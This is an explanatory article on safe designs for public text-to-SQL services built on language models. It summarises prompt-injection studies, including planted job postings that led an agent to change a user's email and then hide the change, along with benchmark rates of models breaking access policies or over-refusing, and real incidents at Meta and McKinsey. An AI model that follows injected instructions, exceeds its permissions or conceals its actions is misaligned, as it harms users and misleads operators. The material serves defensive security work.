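# Safe designs for letting untrusted users query data through a language model

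## Letting outsiders query a database through a language model

A database stores an organisation's records in tables, which programs usually read with SQL, the standard language for relational databases. Few customers can write SQL. Text-to-SQL systems let them ask questions in ordinary language, and a large language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) writes the SQL. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as generating, from a database and a question, a query that correctly answers the question when the database runs it.

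A shop, an airline or a job board can let the public query its database through a language model. The public are untrusted users, meaning people outside the organisation who may try to get more access than they are entitled to. The query the model generates deserves no more trust than the user, whose words help shape it, so safety has to come from the software around the model.

### A bookshop and a three-line query

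An online bookshop might have a database with four tables. Each table is like a spreadsheet, with one kind of fact in each column and one record in each row.

| Table | What one row holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| customers | a customer's number, name, email and postal address | the customer, on opening an account |
| orders | an order's number, date and status, the book, and the number of the customer who placed it | the shop's software |
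| books | a title, its author, price and stock | the shop's staff |
| reviews | the number of the book, the number of the reviewer, and free text | any customer |

Customer 5 has logged in and asks what she has ordered and whether it has shipped. A suitable query takes three lines:

```sql
SELECT order_id, order_date, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 5;
```

The query returns the order number, date and status from the orders table for every row in which the customer number is 5. Its first line holds the select list, the second the table list and the third the qualification, which restricts the rows. These terms come from *Querying a Table*, a page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system.

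The qualification in the third line is optional. Without it, the query still runs without an error but returns every order the shop has ever taken. An asterisk in the first line selects all columns, so a query on the customers table would return addresses along with names. A JOIN matches rows from two tables, such as orders and the books they refer to, and functions such as AVG compute a figure over many rows. SQL can also change data. INSERT adds rows, UPDATE alters them, and DELETE removes them.

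### The path from question to answer

Software between the website and the model builds the prompts and runs the queries. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Langchain, a library that developers use to connect models to databases. Langchain first sends the model a prompt containing fixed instructions, a description of the tables and the user's question. The model writes an SQL query, and Langchain stops it there because the model would otherwise invent the results. Langchain then runs the query, adds the real results to the prompt and calls the model again for an answer in plain language.

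In the bookshop, control over the content changes hands several times along this path.

| Step | What passes along | Who controls its content |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 5 asks | the question | customer 5 |
| The application builds the prompt | instructions, table descriptions, the question | the developer, apart from the question |
| The model writes the query | SQL | the model, under the influence of everything in the prompt |
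| The database runs the query | a request from the application's database account | the shop, which sets that account's permissions |
| The database returns rows | stored data | whoever wrote the data, including reviewers |
| The model writes the answer | ordinary prose | the model, under the influence of the question and the rows |

After the application has built its prompt, the shop has firm control only at the step where the database runs the query. The shop also knows from the login that this session belongs to customer 5, and no chat message can change that fact. If the application merely writes "the user is customer 5" into the prompt, the fact becomes ordinary text that the model may leave out of the query.

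Some systems repeat this process several times. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a SQL agent that reads the rows from one query, checks whether they are enough, and writes further queries or Python code until they are. In each extra round, the stored data can influence the next query as well as the final answer.

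### Six harms

A safe design must limit six harms: reading other people's data, changing or deleting data, inferring private data from permitted results, exhausting the server, running code outside the database, and wrong answers that users rely on. Many of these harms predate language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use.

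The most obvious harm is that one customer can read another's data, such as a home address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a documented case in which a public chatbot looked up orders by number and the system behind it did not check whether the person asking owned the order, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The same harm can occur without an attacker. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview*, the documentation for a database feature that filters rows by user, warns that a model may answer a well-intentioned question with an overly broad query.

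An attacker can change or delete data only by running one of SQL's write statements from an account with permission to run it. A model-generated UPDATE could mark an unpaid order as paid. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an intruder can change information without being able to see it, so hiding query results does not prevent this harm.

An inference leak happens when someone learns a forbidden fact by combining answers that are each permitted. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a policy hides the salary column but leaves hourly wage and hours worked readable, so a user can multiply them to find the salary range. The bookshop's averages can leak in a similar way. If only one customer lives in a village, the average spending of customers there is her spending.

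An attacker can overload the server without reading any forbidden data. With 100,000 reviews and a million orders, a short query that pairs every review with every order makes the database generate 100 billion pairs, and other customers' pages may stop loading while it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list wasted resources and a server crash among the aims of someone attacking an SQL agent.

When the system also draws charts or does statistics, the model often writes programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, so code can run outside the database. SQL is a specialised language and databases have their own access controls, but a Python program can contact outside servers or alter other systems on the same machine unless something confines it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats sandboxing (running the code in an isolated environment) as mandatory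 wherever a model's Python runs.

A query that breaks no rules can still give a wrong answer. For example, the model may count cancelled orders as delivered, and a customer then misses the deadline for a refund. Access controls can contribute to wrong answers. Fei and colleagues note that some databases silently mask values the user isn't allowed to see, so the results don't match the question and are hard to debug. Attackers can also cause wrong answers by planting text in the database, as Pedro and colleagues did to make a job-board chatbot give false replies.

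### Two attackers

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. An attacker who is a customer, or has a customer's login, can type it into the chat. An attacker can also plant it in the data, for example in a book review, and it reaches the model when another customer's question causes the database to return that review. This second kind is called stored injection, and the attacker may never open the chat. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the two routes direct and indirect attacks.

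Language models are open to prompt injection because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a system that an attacker can induce to use its own authority on the attacker's behalf.

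The two attackers exploit different people's access. Someone who types an attack into the chat works within his own session, so limiting each session to the customer's own rows leaves him little to steal. Planted text takes effect in the victim's session. When customer 5 asks about a book and the query returns the hostile review, the model is working with her access, and the attacker may try to have her address sent out, for example inside a link in the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach the same result for a booking assistant. Giving the assistant only the user's own level of access stops a malicious user from reading other people's calendars, but it does not protect against instructions hidden in the descriptions of events that other people created.

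The reviews table is the most exposed of the four bookshop tables because any customer can write free text in it. Names and addresses in the customers table also come from outsiders. Text that staff write, such as book titles, carries less risk, partly because a company can usually find out which employee wrote it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about internal documents.

### Staff and outsiders

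Much of the practical advice on text-to-SQL is meant for systems used by an organisation's own employees, and its assumptions fail when the users are members of the public.

An analyst at the bookshop who is already allowed to read every order gains nothing by tricking the model into showing her one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this reasoning to an email assistant that runs with exactly its user's privileges, and conclude that the user has no motive to attack it. A customer does have a motive, because the database account behind the chatbot can typically read all customers' orders, while she has a right only to her own. Employment status is only a rough guide to who is untrusted. A sales analyst who is not allowed to see personnel records becomes an untrusted user as soon as the model's account can read them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in shared computer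 systems is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

Approval by the requester also depends on the requester being honest. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends that organisations let users review and override generated SQL in critical applications such as finance and healthcare. This is sensible for an analyst who wants a correct figure and can catch the model's mistakes, but an attacker who asks for other people's addresses will approve the query that fetches them. Approval still has some value against planted text, where the requester is the victim. However, a bookshop customer cannot be expected to read SQL, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An employee who reviews an outsider's query has an incentive to protect the data, but the review slows answers and takes staff time.

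### Least privilege and the enforcement point

The account should therefore have as little access beyond what the customer is entitled to see as the service permits. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle least privilege, meaning that each program and user should hold only the permissions their job requires. They argued that it limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as from misuse. Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* advises that the application connect to the database through an account with only the access it needs, which should be read-only if the application never writes. The bookshop's question service doesn't need to write to any table, and perhaps doesn't need to read email addresses.

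However, the account has the same permissions for every customer, so those permissions can't keep customer 5 from reading customer 6's data. Some component has to apply an access policy, a set of rules for which rows, columns and operations each user may use. Google Cloud gives the example of an airline passenger, user 12345, who asks where her bag is. The application gives the database her number from the login, and the database lets the query read only her rows, no matter how she phrases the question or what SQL the model writes.

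An enforcement point is a component that applies the access policy and that the model cannot influence. It may sit inside the database or in ordinary software in front of it. It should satisfy Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, so a customer number that the model copied from a conversation is not enough. A second path to the data, such as a reporting tool that the model can also call, also violates the principle. Fei and colleagues measure how well text-to-SQL systems comply with access rules, but they still hold that enforcement should remain deterministic and in the database. A prompt instruction to show customer 5 only her own orders is not an enforcement point, and Pedro and colleagues bypassed restrictions of that kind.

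### The worst-output test

A design limits harm, rather than only making it less likely, if some harms remain impossible even when the model writes the worst output it can. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues build their designs on a similar rule, that once a model has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful consequences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC similarly advises reducing the risk and impact instead of hoping for a fix, and considering that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

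Suppose the bookshop's application connects through an account that can read and write everything, as Pedro and colleagues' test site did. The worst query could then read every customer's address or delete the orders table. A read-only account prevents changes and deletions but leaves every address readable. If the database also restricts customer 5's session to her own rows in the customers and orders tables, the worst query can no longer return customer 6's address, though it can still tie up the server. The model's answer could also still be wrong, for example by reporting a lost parcel as delivered. To prevent such errors, the shop would have to show her the rows themselves, because access rules don't control what the model writes.

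Unauthorised access is impossible only if the enforcement point has no flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so it is hard to prove that a system meets it. Faults in a protection mechanism also go unnoticed in normal use because ordinary users do not probe for them. They recommended keeping such mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line and refusing access by default, so that a mistake tends to be noticed when a legitimate user is refused access.

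A service that refuses every question passes the worst-output test, so a design also needs a measure of usefulness. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query. Most benchmarks compute it with unrestricted access to the database, so they count a correct query as a success even if the user's permissions would block it. Fei and colleagues describe a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The model writes a correct query, but the database rejects it because the analyst is not allowed to read the employees table, and she gets neither an answer nor a proper refusal.

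## Why instructions to the model do not secure the data

The easiest way to restrict a question service is to write the access policy into the prompt. The bookshop's developer states in the fixed instructions that the customer is number 5, that queries may return only her own rows, and that the model must refuse any other request. The application then runs whatever SQL the model returns, through an account that can read every table. This is the weakest design because nothing outside the model enforces the policy.

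### How a rule in the prompt works

A language model receives the rule, the table descriptions and the customer's message as one sequence of text. From that sequence it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so the probability of a complete query is a product, which Fei and colleagues express in roughly this form, where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the query:

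```
P(query | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)
```

A rule in the prompt changes how likely the model is to write a given query. It can make a query for every customer's address very unlikely, but not impossible. Setting the model to pick the most likely token every time makes its output nearly repeatable. That does not help much here, because the attacker writes part of the prompt and can reword that part until the forbidden query becomes the most likely one. Constrained decoding, by contrast, blocks forbidden tokens outright and belongs with intermediate query languages.

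A prompt rule therefore fails the worst-output test, because the worst query the model can write is the same with or without the rule. Even a low failure rate gives limited protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### The 2023 attacks on a job board

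Pedro and colleagues tested this design in 2023 and published their paper at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2025. They built a small job board with one table of users and one of job postings, and gave it a Langchain chatbot running on GPT-3.5, a current OpenAI model at the time. They gave the chatbot's database account full access so that the model would be the only safeguard.

They ran seven attacks, 30 times each where the setup allowed, against two versions of the chatbot. One could run a single query per question, and the other, an agent, could run several.

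| Attack | Prompt | One query per question | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | unrestricted | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's record | unrestricted | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole users table | unrestricted | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule against writing | restricted | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | restricted | 100% | 100% |
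| Falsify answers through a planted job posting | restricted | 100% | 60% |
| Change a user's email address through a planted job posting | restricted | not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks required no skill, because the chatbot carried out plain requests. Restrictions in the prompt stopped some crude attempts. When the prompt forbade changes to the database, the chatbot refused a blunt demand to ignore the rule and delete a table, but a more elaborate message got past the rule. When the prompt limited answers to the asker's own rows, a simple request for someone else's email address produced a query that returned nothing, but a false claim about identity got past that restriction.

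The last attack in the table did the most damage. An attacker stored text in a job posting. When another visitor asked an ordinary question about postings, the agent changed a third person's email address to one the attacker controlled, which would let the attacker take over that person's account. The agent then answered the visitor's question normally, leaving out the malicious posting.

Pedro and colleagues picked these seven attacks as representative examples from many, so a rate of 100% means that a working attack worked reliably, not that a typical attacker would always succeed. Their restrictions were fairly simple, and they accept that longer prompts with examples of malicious input might hold up better. However, they know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every possible input.

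The researchers repeated the attacks on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the agent. On the other four models and GPT-3.5, every attack on a restricted prompt succeeded at least in part, except one on GPT-4. The paper's text and table disagree about which attack GPT-4 resisted, but the surrounding discussion suggests it was the email change. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address, but then either revealed the change in their answers or got stuck repeating it. Pedro and colleagues attribute these slips to trouble following complicated instructions, not to the models detecting the attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and needed the most complex attacks.

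### Tests on models from 2026

Those results are now out of date. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques in April 2026 and had no success against the newer models in their study. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions no longer worked reliably. They did not develop stronger prompts, so their study does not show that the models resist new attacks.

Their own measurements concern a weakness that does not involve SQL. They built a concert-ticket site whose assistant could fetch any web address from inside the site's server, including administrative pages that outsiders could not reach. They tried four direct attacks: probing the server's internal services, reading user records, deleting a user, and making a change without seeing any response. They ran each attack ten times on each of seven models.

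Without restrictions in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B failed every trial. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 failed seven to ten trials of each attack. Gemini 3 Pro Preview resisted every trial of two attacks but disclosed user records in seven trials and deleted a user in all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted every trial. When the prompt included a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse everything else, all seven models resisted all four direct attacks.

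Planted text was harder to stop. The researchers hid instructions in a concert review, which reached the assistant when another user asked about the concert. Before they restricted the prompt, this attack succeeded in six of ten trials on Llama and five of ten on GPT-oss 120B. Afterwards, it succeeded every time on Llama and never on GPT-oss. The restriction may not have caused Llama's worse result, because the researchers also rewrote the planted text to counter the new rule. The attack failed on the other five models both before and after the change.

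Even if the ten trials had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not independent, because the researchers ran all ten in a single conversation, where each refusal could influence the next. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the researchers repeated the same request.

### A benchmark with ordinary questions

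Fei and colleagues tested how often models break an access policy without an attack. They built 21,502 cases by pairing questions from three existing text-to-SQL benchmarks (Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench), which together cover 53 databases, with invented job roles such as sales analyst or financial auditor. A language model drafted the roles and their permissions, and four people with database expertise reviewed the set for each database.

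In each case the prompt contains the question, the table descriptions, the role and its policy, which lists the columns the role may use and for which operations. The model must return either a query or a refusal. To find the right decision, ordinary software parses the benchmark's reference query, lists the permissions it needs, and checks whether the role holds all of them. Each response then falls into one of six categories.

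| Category | Does the policy allow the question? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | yes | permitted query, right result |
| Wrong (W) | yes | permitted query, wrong result |
| Over-refusal (OR) | yes | refusal |
| Proper refusal (PR) | no | refusal |
| Violation correct (VC) | no, or the query itself exceeds the policy | right result |
| Violation wrong (VW) | no, or the query itself exceeds the policy | wrong result |

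The violation rate is the share of all N cases that end in a violation. Safe execution accuracy (Safe-EX) measures usefulness as the share of the N₊ policy-permitted questions that get a correct and permitted query.

```
Violation rate = (VC + VW) / N
Safe-EX = C / N₊
```

Violation rates differed greatly between models. The last two in the table are small models that their developers trained specifically to write SQL.

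| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.6% | 12.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3-SQLCoder-8B | 50.4% | 66.2% | not reported |

The specialised models effectively ignored the policy. SQLCoder did not properly refuse a single forbidden question on Spider, so its violation rate was close to the share of questions it should have refused. The stronger models violated the policy far less often, but their violation rates rose on harder databases. GPT-5's Safe-EX fell from 67.6% on Spider to 28.7% on LiveSQLBench, which imitates large company databases. Violations were also more common when the reference query joined more tables.

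These are ordinary benchmark questions, each paired at random with a role, so the rates reflect the mistakes models make for honest users. An attacker would choose questions to raise those rates. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models from both companies may do better.

Not every violation leaks data. Fei and colleagues count a query as a violation if the model should have refused, even when the query reads only permitted columns and gives a useless answer. For GPT-5-mini on BIRD, about 65% of violations were harmless in this way. The model tried to read real forbidden columns in about 4.5% of cases, which is still far too often for a public service that holds home addresses.

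The main benchmark tests restrictions on columns and operations, whereas the bookshop mostly needs to restrict rows. Fei and colleagues ran a small extra test of row rules on 298 cases from five Spider databases. GPT-5 broke the policy in 2.2% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8%. Both also wrongly refused more than 9% of all cases, several times their rate on the main Spider test.

### Hiding what the user may not see

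A developer might try leaving forbidden tables and columns out of the prompt to keep the model from naming them. When Fei and colleagues tested this on BIRD, the violation rate fell from 49.9% to 40.1% for DeepSeek V3.2's coding variant but rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5-mini.

Without a description of the missing columns, GPT-5-mini more often answered from the remaining columns when it should have refused. It also tried to read real forbidden columns about twice as often, although the prompt no longer mentioned them. Column names are often easy to guess. For example, a customers table that shows a name and a city probably has an address too.

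### A second model as a guard

Another common proposal is to have a second model check the first. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with a single model that both wrote the query and applied the policy. In the two-model design, the first model wrote SQL without seeing the policy, and the second read the SQL, the user's identity and the policy, then allowed or denied the query. The test cases were built from Spider and BIRD, with policies written as PostgreSQL permission statements and four roles per database, ranging from full access to very little.

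Adding a second model as a verifier usually helped. Each system received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a system lets forbidden queries through and when it blocks permitted ones. Without worked examples in the prompt, the verifier raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. With worked examples, it lowered the score on both, including a drop from 0.83 to 0.78 on Spider, so the paper's claim that the pair consistently outperforms the single model is too strong.

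The verifier was also less accurate with long policies. On BIRD, the pair wrongly permitted 5.5% of queries when policies averaged about 2,700 characters, 17.3% at about 8,000 and 33.0% at about 22,700. At the longest length, a single model with worked examples was safer, wrongly permitting 19.2%. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may handle long policies better. Still, the task does not need a language model. Klisura and colleagues produced the correct decisions with an ordinary program that compares each query with the policy, and its accuracy does not fall as the policy grows.

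Pedro and colleagues built an injection detector, a language model that checks the database's results before the main model sees them and stops the process if they appear to contain an attack. In a test on a bookshop application, it caught both of their planted-text attacks and added about 0.4 seconds per question. They call it a partial mitigation because an attacker can try to inject instructions into the detector too.

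Pedro and colleagues reran their existing attacks without adapting them to the detector, and Klisura and colleagues used no attacker, so neither study tests the harder case of an attacker who knows about the detector and adapts. The nearest evidence comes from the ticket site, where Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rewrote their planted review to get around a prompt rule, which is a weaker defence than a separate detector. The rewritten review failed on six models but succeeded every time on the seventh.

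A guard model may also well miss the same attacks as the model it protects if the two are copies of one model or were trained on similar data. Their combined miss rate would then be higher than the one in 10,000 expected from two models that each miss 1% of attacks independently. A detector is a reasonable way to reduce the number of attacks that get through, provided the data stays protected when it misses one.

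### Whether better models will solve the problem

Others argue that this problem is temporary, because models have improved quickly and a shop could wait for one that follows its rules.

The trend supports part of this view. Every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 2023, while two of the seven models tested in April 2026 resisted every trial. In the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had a 79% lower violation rate than GPT-4o-mini on Spider, even though it refused fewer permitted questions. Reasoning also helps. DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning variant violated the policy in 2.1% of Spider cases, compared with 33.6% for its coding variant.

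However, the gains shrink on harder databases. The same step from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini cut violations by 57% on BIRD but only 22% on LiveSQLBench. Being better at SQL does not make a model more compliant either. Snowflake trained a model to reason about SQL, and it gave more correct answers than the model it was built on. But it violated policy about as often on two benchmarks and more often on the third. In some cases it concluded that it should refuse and then wrote a query anyway.

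Developers can also train a model to respect access rules, but this tends to make it refuse too many permitted questions. Fei and colleagues trained SQLCoder on Spider cases and cut its violation rate there from 50.4% to 5.6%. But it also refused permitted questions in 20.4% of all cases, up from none, and its Safe-EX dropped from 60.5% to 45.2%. A second model trained in the same way had a Safe-EX of only 3.5% on LiveSQLBench, which it had not seen in training.

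A model with no recorded failures could still fail, because a test covers a finite list of inputs and an attacker can write others. The shop also does not control the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that resistance depends on the model, its provider, the prompt and the wording of the attack, so changing supplier could change the level of protection. If a future model broke the rules once in ten million attempts, a shop might reasonably accept that risk for low-value data. It has little reason to accept it for home addresses, because the database can apply the same rule to every query, whatever the model writes.

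### Why the model should still see the policy

The policy is still useful in the prompt even when it is enforced elsewhere. The sales analyst in Section 1 got neither an answer nor a proper refusal because the model wrote a query that her permissions blocked. Fei and colleagues argue that a checker that only accepts or rejects queries does not solve this problem, because it cannot show whether the model should have refused earlier or missed a permitted way of answering.

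Suppose customer 5, who is allowed to see only her own orders, asks how many people in her town bought a certain novel. If the model hasn't been told this rule, it writes a query that counts all orders, the database rejects it, and she sees an error or waits while the model tries again. If the model has been told the rule, it can say at once that it can't show other people's purchases and offer the book's average rating instead. If it gets the rule wrong, she may get a poor answer, but the database still blocks access to other customers' orders.

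The benchmark results also suggest stating the policy explicitly in the prompt, since leaving out forbidden columns made GPT-5-mini worse at refusing. But Pedro and colleagues cite attacks that make a model reveal its prompt, so the shop should assume that customers can read the policy. It can safely tell the model that customers may see only their own orders, but it should leave out passwords, internal notes and the names of anything whose existence is secret.

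## Query templates that the model can only choose and fill in

If a prompt cannot stop a model from writing a harmful query, a developer can write every query the service may run, leaving slots for values such as dates. The model reads the customer's question, picks one of these query templates and fills in the values, and ordinary software runs the query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern and compare the model to a switch statement, the construct in many programming languages that picks one branch from a fixed list. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order, send her to the settings page for her password, or send her to the settings page for her payment details.

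### One template in the bookshop

Suppose customer 5 asks what she ordered in September. The bookshop's developer has prepared a template named `orders_between`:

```sql
SELECT order_id, order_date, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :me
  AND order_date BETWEEN :from AND :to;
```

The words that begin with a colon are placeholders for values. The model receives the question, today's date and a list of templates with a short description of each. It returns only a template name and two dates:

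```json
{"template": "orders_between", "from": "2026-09-01", "to": "2026-09-30"}
```

The application does the rest:

1. It looks up the template name in its own list and rejects any name that is not there.
2. It checks that both values are real dates, that the first is not later than the second, and that the period is no longer than the shop allows.
3. It takes the customer number from the login session and uses it for `:me`.
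4. It sends the template and the three values to the database and displays the rows on the page.

The model never sees the rows, so text planted in them cannot influence it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this restriction in the pattern for that reason, and they describe the result as immune to prompt injection. That is true for stored injection, but a customer who types an attack into the chat can still influence which template the model picks. Because every template on this list returns only her own orders, the worst output is a useless answer built from rows she is already allowed to see.

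A developer can easily lose this protection while making the service more pleasant to use. If the model rewrites the rows as prose, it reads text from the database. The same happens if the application adds earlier results to the prompt so that customer 5 can ask whether "the second one" has shipped. The application can instead record which rows it displayed and let the model return "row 2".

Each template must also be harmless for every value the model might supply. That rules out the average spending by village from Section 1.

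### Taking the customer's identity from the login

Now suppose the developer replaces `:me` with `:customer` and lets the model fill it in. Customer 5 still usually gets her own orders. But if she persuades the model that she is customer 6, the model fills in 6 and the database returns customer 6's orders. Customer numbers often run in sequence, so she could write a script that requests every customer's orders. Checking the type of the value does not help, since 5 and 6 are both valid numbers.

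A template that looks up one order by its number must also require `customer_id = :me`, or a customer can read other people's orders by changing the number. The public chatbot in Section 1 that gave out other customers' shipping details had this flaw, which security specialists call broken object-level authorisation.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest two protections for a customer service chatbot. The system can block the model from other users' data for the whole session, or it can ask the user for credentials when the model tries to take an action such as returning an order. The bookshop gets the first protection from `:me`. The credential check is worth adding to templates that change data, because someone else may be using a browser where customer 5 is still logged in.

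In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through High Touch Support, an AI assistant that helps people who are locked out of their accounts and can email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, attributes the takeovers to a bug in a separate code path that kept the system from properly checking that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. An attacker could therefore receive a reset link for someone else's account and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

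Meta discovered the flaw on May 31. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports 20,225 accounts and adds that another of Meta's filings dates the incident to April 17. SecurityWeek points out that 20,225 may be too high, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that list about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000.

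Meta maintains that the AI agent did not cause the failure. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the case barely counts as prompt injection, because Meta had let the chatbot take a person through the whole recovery process. On either view, the missing control was outside the model. Binding a value prevents it from rewriting the query, but that would not have helped here, because an attacker's email address is a valid value.

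A locked-out user has no login session, so the application cannot get her identity from one. It can still read the email address from the account record, so the password reset template needs no slot for it. Meta instead plans to keep accepting an address and to check it against the account before sending a link. Removing the slot leaves less code that could fail, but users who have lost access to the mailbox on record would need another way to prove who they are.

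### Why a bound value cannot become SQL

The model's reply is untrusted, so the values in it need the same care as text that a stranger types into a web form. The danger comes from software that builds a query by joining pieces of text. If the bookshop built its author search that way, a search for O'Brien would produce this:

```sql
SELECT title, price FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien';
```

The apostrophe in "O'Brien" ends the quoted text early. The database then parses `Brien` as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker could use this for SQL injection by choosing text after the apostrophe that forms valid SQL, which the database would run.

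A bound parameter prevents it by keeping the value separate from the command. The application first sends the database the command with a placeholder, `WHERE author = :author`. The database works out which table and columns the command uses and what it compares, and only then takes in the value. The structure of the command is fixed by that point, so the database only compares the value with the author column, whatever characters the value contains. Hostile text in a date or a name therefore cannot add another table to `orders_between` or remove its condition on `:me`. Some database libraries imitate this by quoting the value themselves and sending it inside the command as a single piece of text, so their protection depends on the quoting code being correct.

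A bound value can still cause harm. SQL's LIKE operator compares text with a pattern, in which a percent sign stands for any run of characters. If a user searched for customers by name and the value was a single percent sign, the query would match every customer. In an example from *SQL Injection*, a guide by Sourcery, which sells code review software, the program neutralises such characters before it binds the value and cuts the input to 64 characters. Dates and whole numbers have no such characters, so developers should prefer them to free text wherever a question allows it.

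### The parts of a query that parameters do not protect

Parameters can stand for values but not for table names, column names or sort orders, according to guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit, cited in D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. The database needs those names to work out the structure of the command before any values arrive. A developer who wants to let customers sort books by price or title may therefore paste the column name into the query, which makes SQL injection possible again. The safe method is for the model to return a word such as "cheapest", which the application looks up in the developer's short list of sort orders. Sourcery recommends a list of permitted names wherever users can influence tables, columns or sort directions.

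A software library can contain the same mistake. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a February 2026 advisory on ormar, a Python library that builds SQL for the developer. Ormar's functions for finding the smallest and largest value in a column put user-supplied column names into the SQL without checking them. A template written with ormar could therefore be open to injection even though it contains no visible SQL. So could a template that calls a function stored in the database, if that function joins text into a query.

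In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall described a flaw of this kind in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, 22 of Lilli's more than 200 documented endpoints (addresses where other programs can send it requests) did not require a login, including one that stored users' searches in the database. The searches arrived as JSON, like the model's reply above, with a field name for every value. The software bound the values correctly but pasted the field names into the SQL.

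CodeWall claims that its automated attack agent gained full read and write access to the live database within two hours. It says 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were exposed. A McKinsey spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the firm had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that anyone unauthorised, including CodeWall, had accessed client data.

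The flaw is therefore well established, but the amount of data it exposed is not. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the attack plausible but objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. He also says its account blurs the distinction between the data its agent could have reached, the data it read and the data it copied. ECO's *Hacker invadiu 'chatbot' interno da McKinsey e identificou documentos sensíveis* (2026), a Portuguese news report, states that CodeWall had access only to the names of the 728,000 files. CodeWall sells security testing, so it gains from a dramatic story, but its founder told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the account before it was published. McKinsey's public statement covers only client data and confirms none of the figures.

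D'Angelo and Kiledjian both class the case as an ordinary application security failure, the kind that can also occur in a system without a chatbot. Getting in did not require tricking a language model.

CodeWall reports that the same database held the instructions for Lilli's models, so an attacker with write access could also have changed those. A bookshop that stored its templates in a table next to the orders would run a similar risk, since one changed row could remove the `:me` condition for every customer. Templates belong with the program code, where the shop records every change and the question service's account has no write access.

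### Similarity matching, verified queries and connector servers

An application can also choose the request without asking a model to name one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version in which developers keep an allowlist of requests that honest customers might make. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The application does the same with the customer's message and compares the two lists, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

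```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

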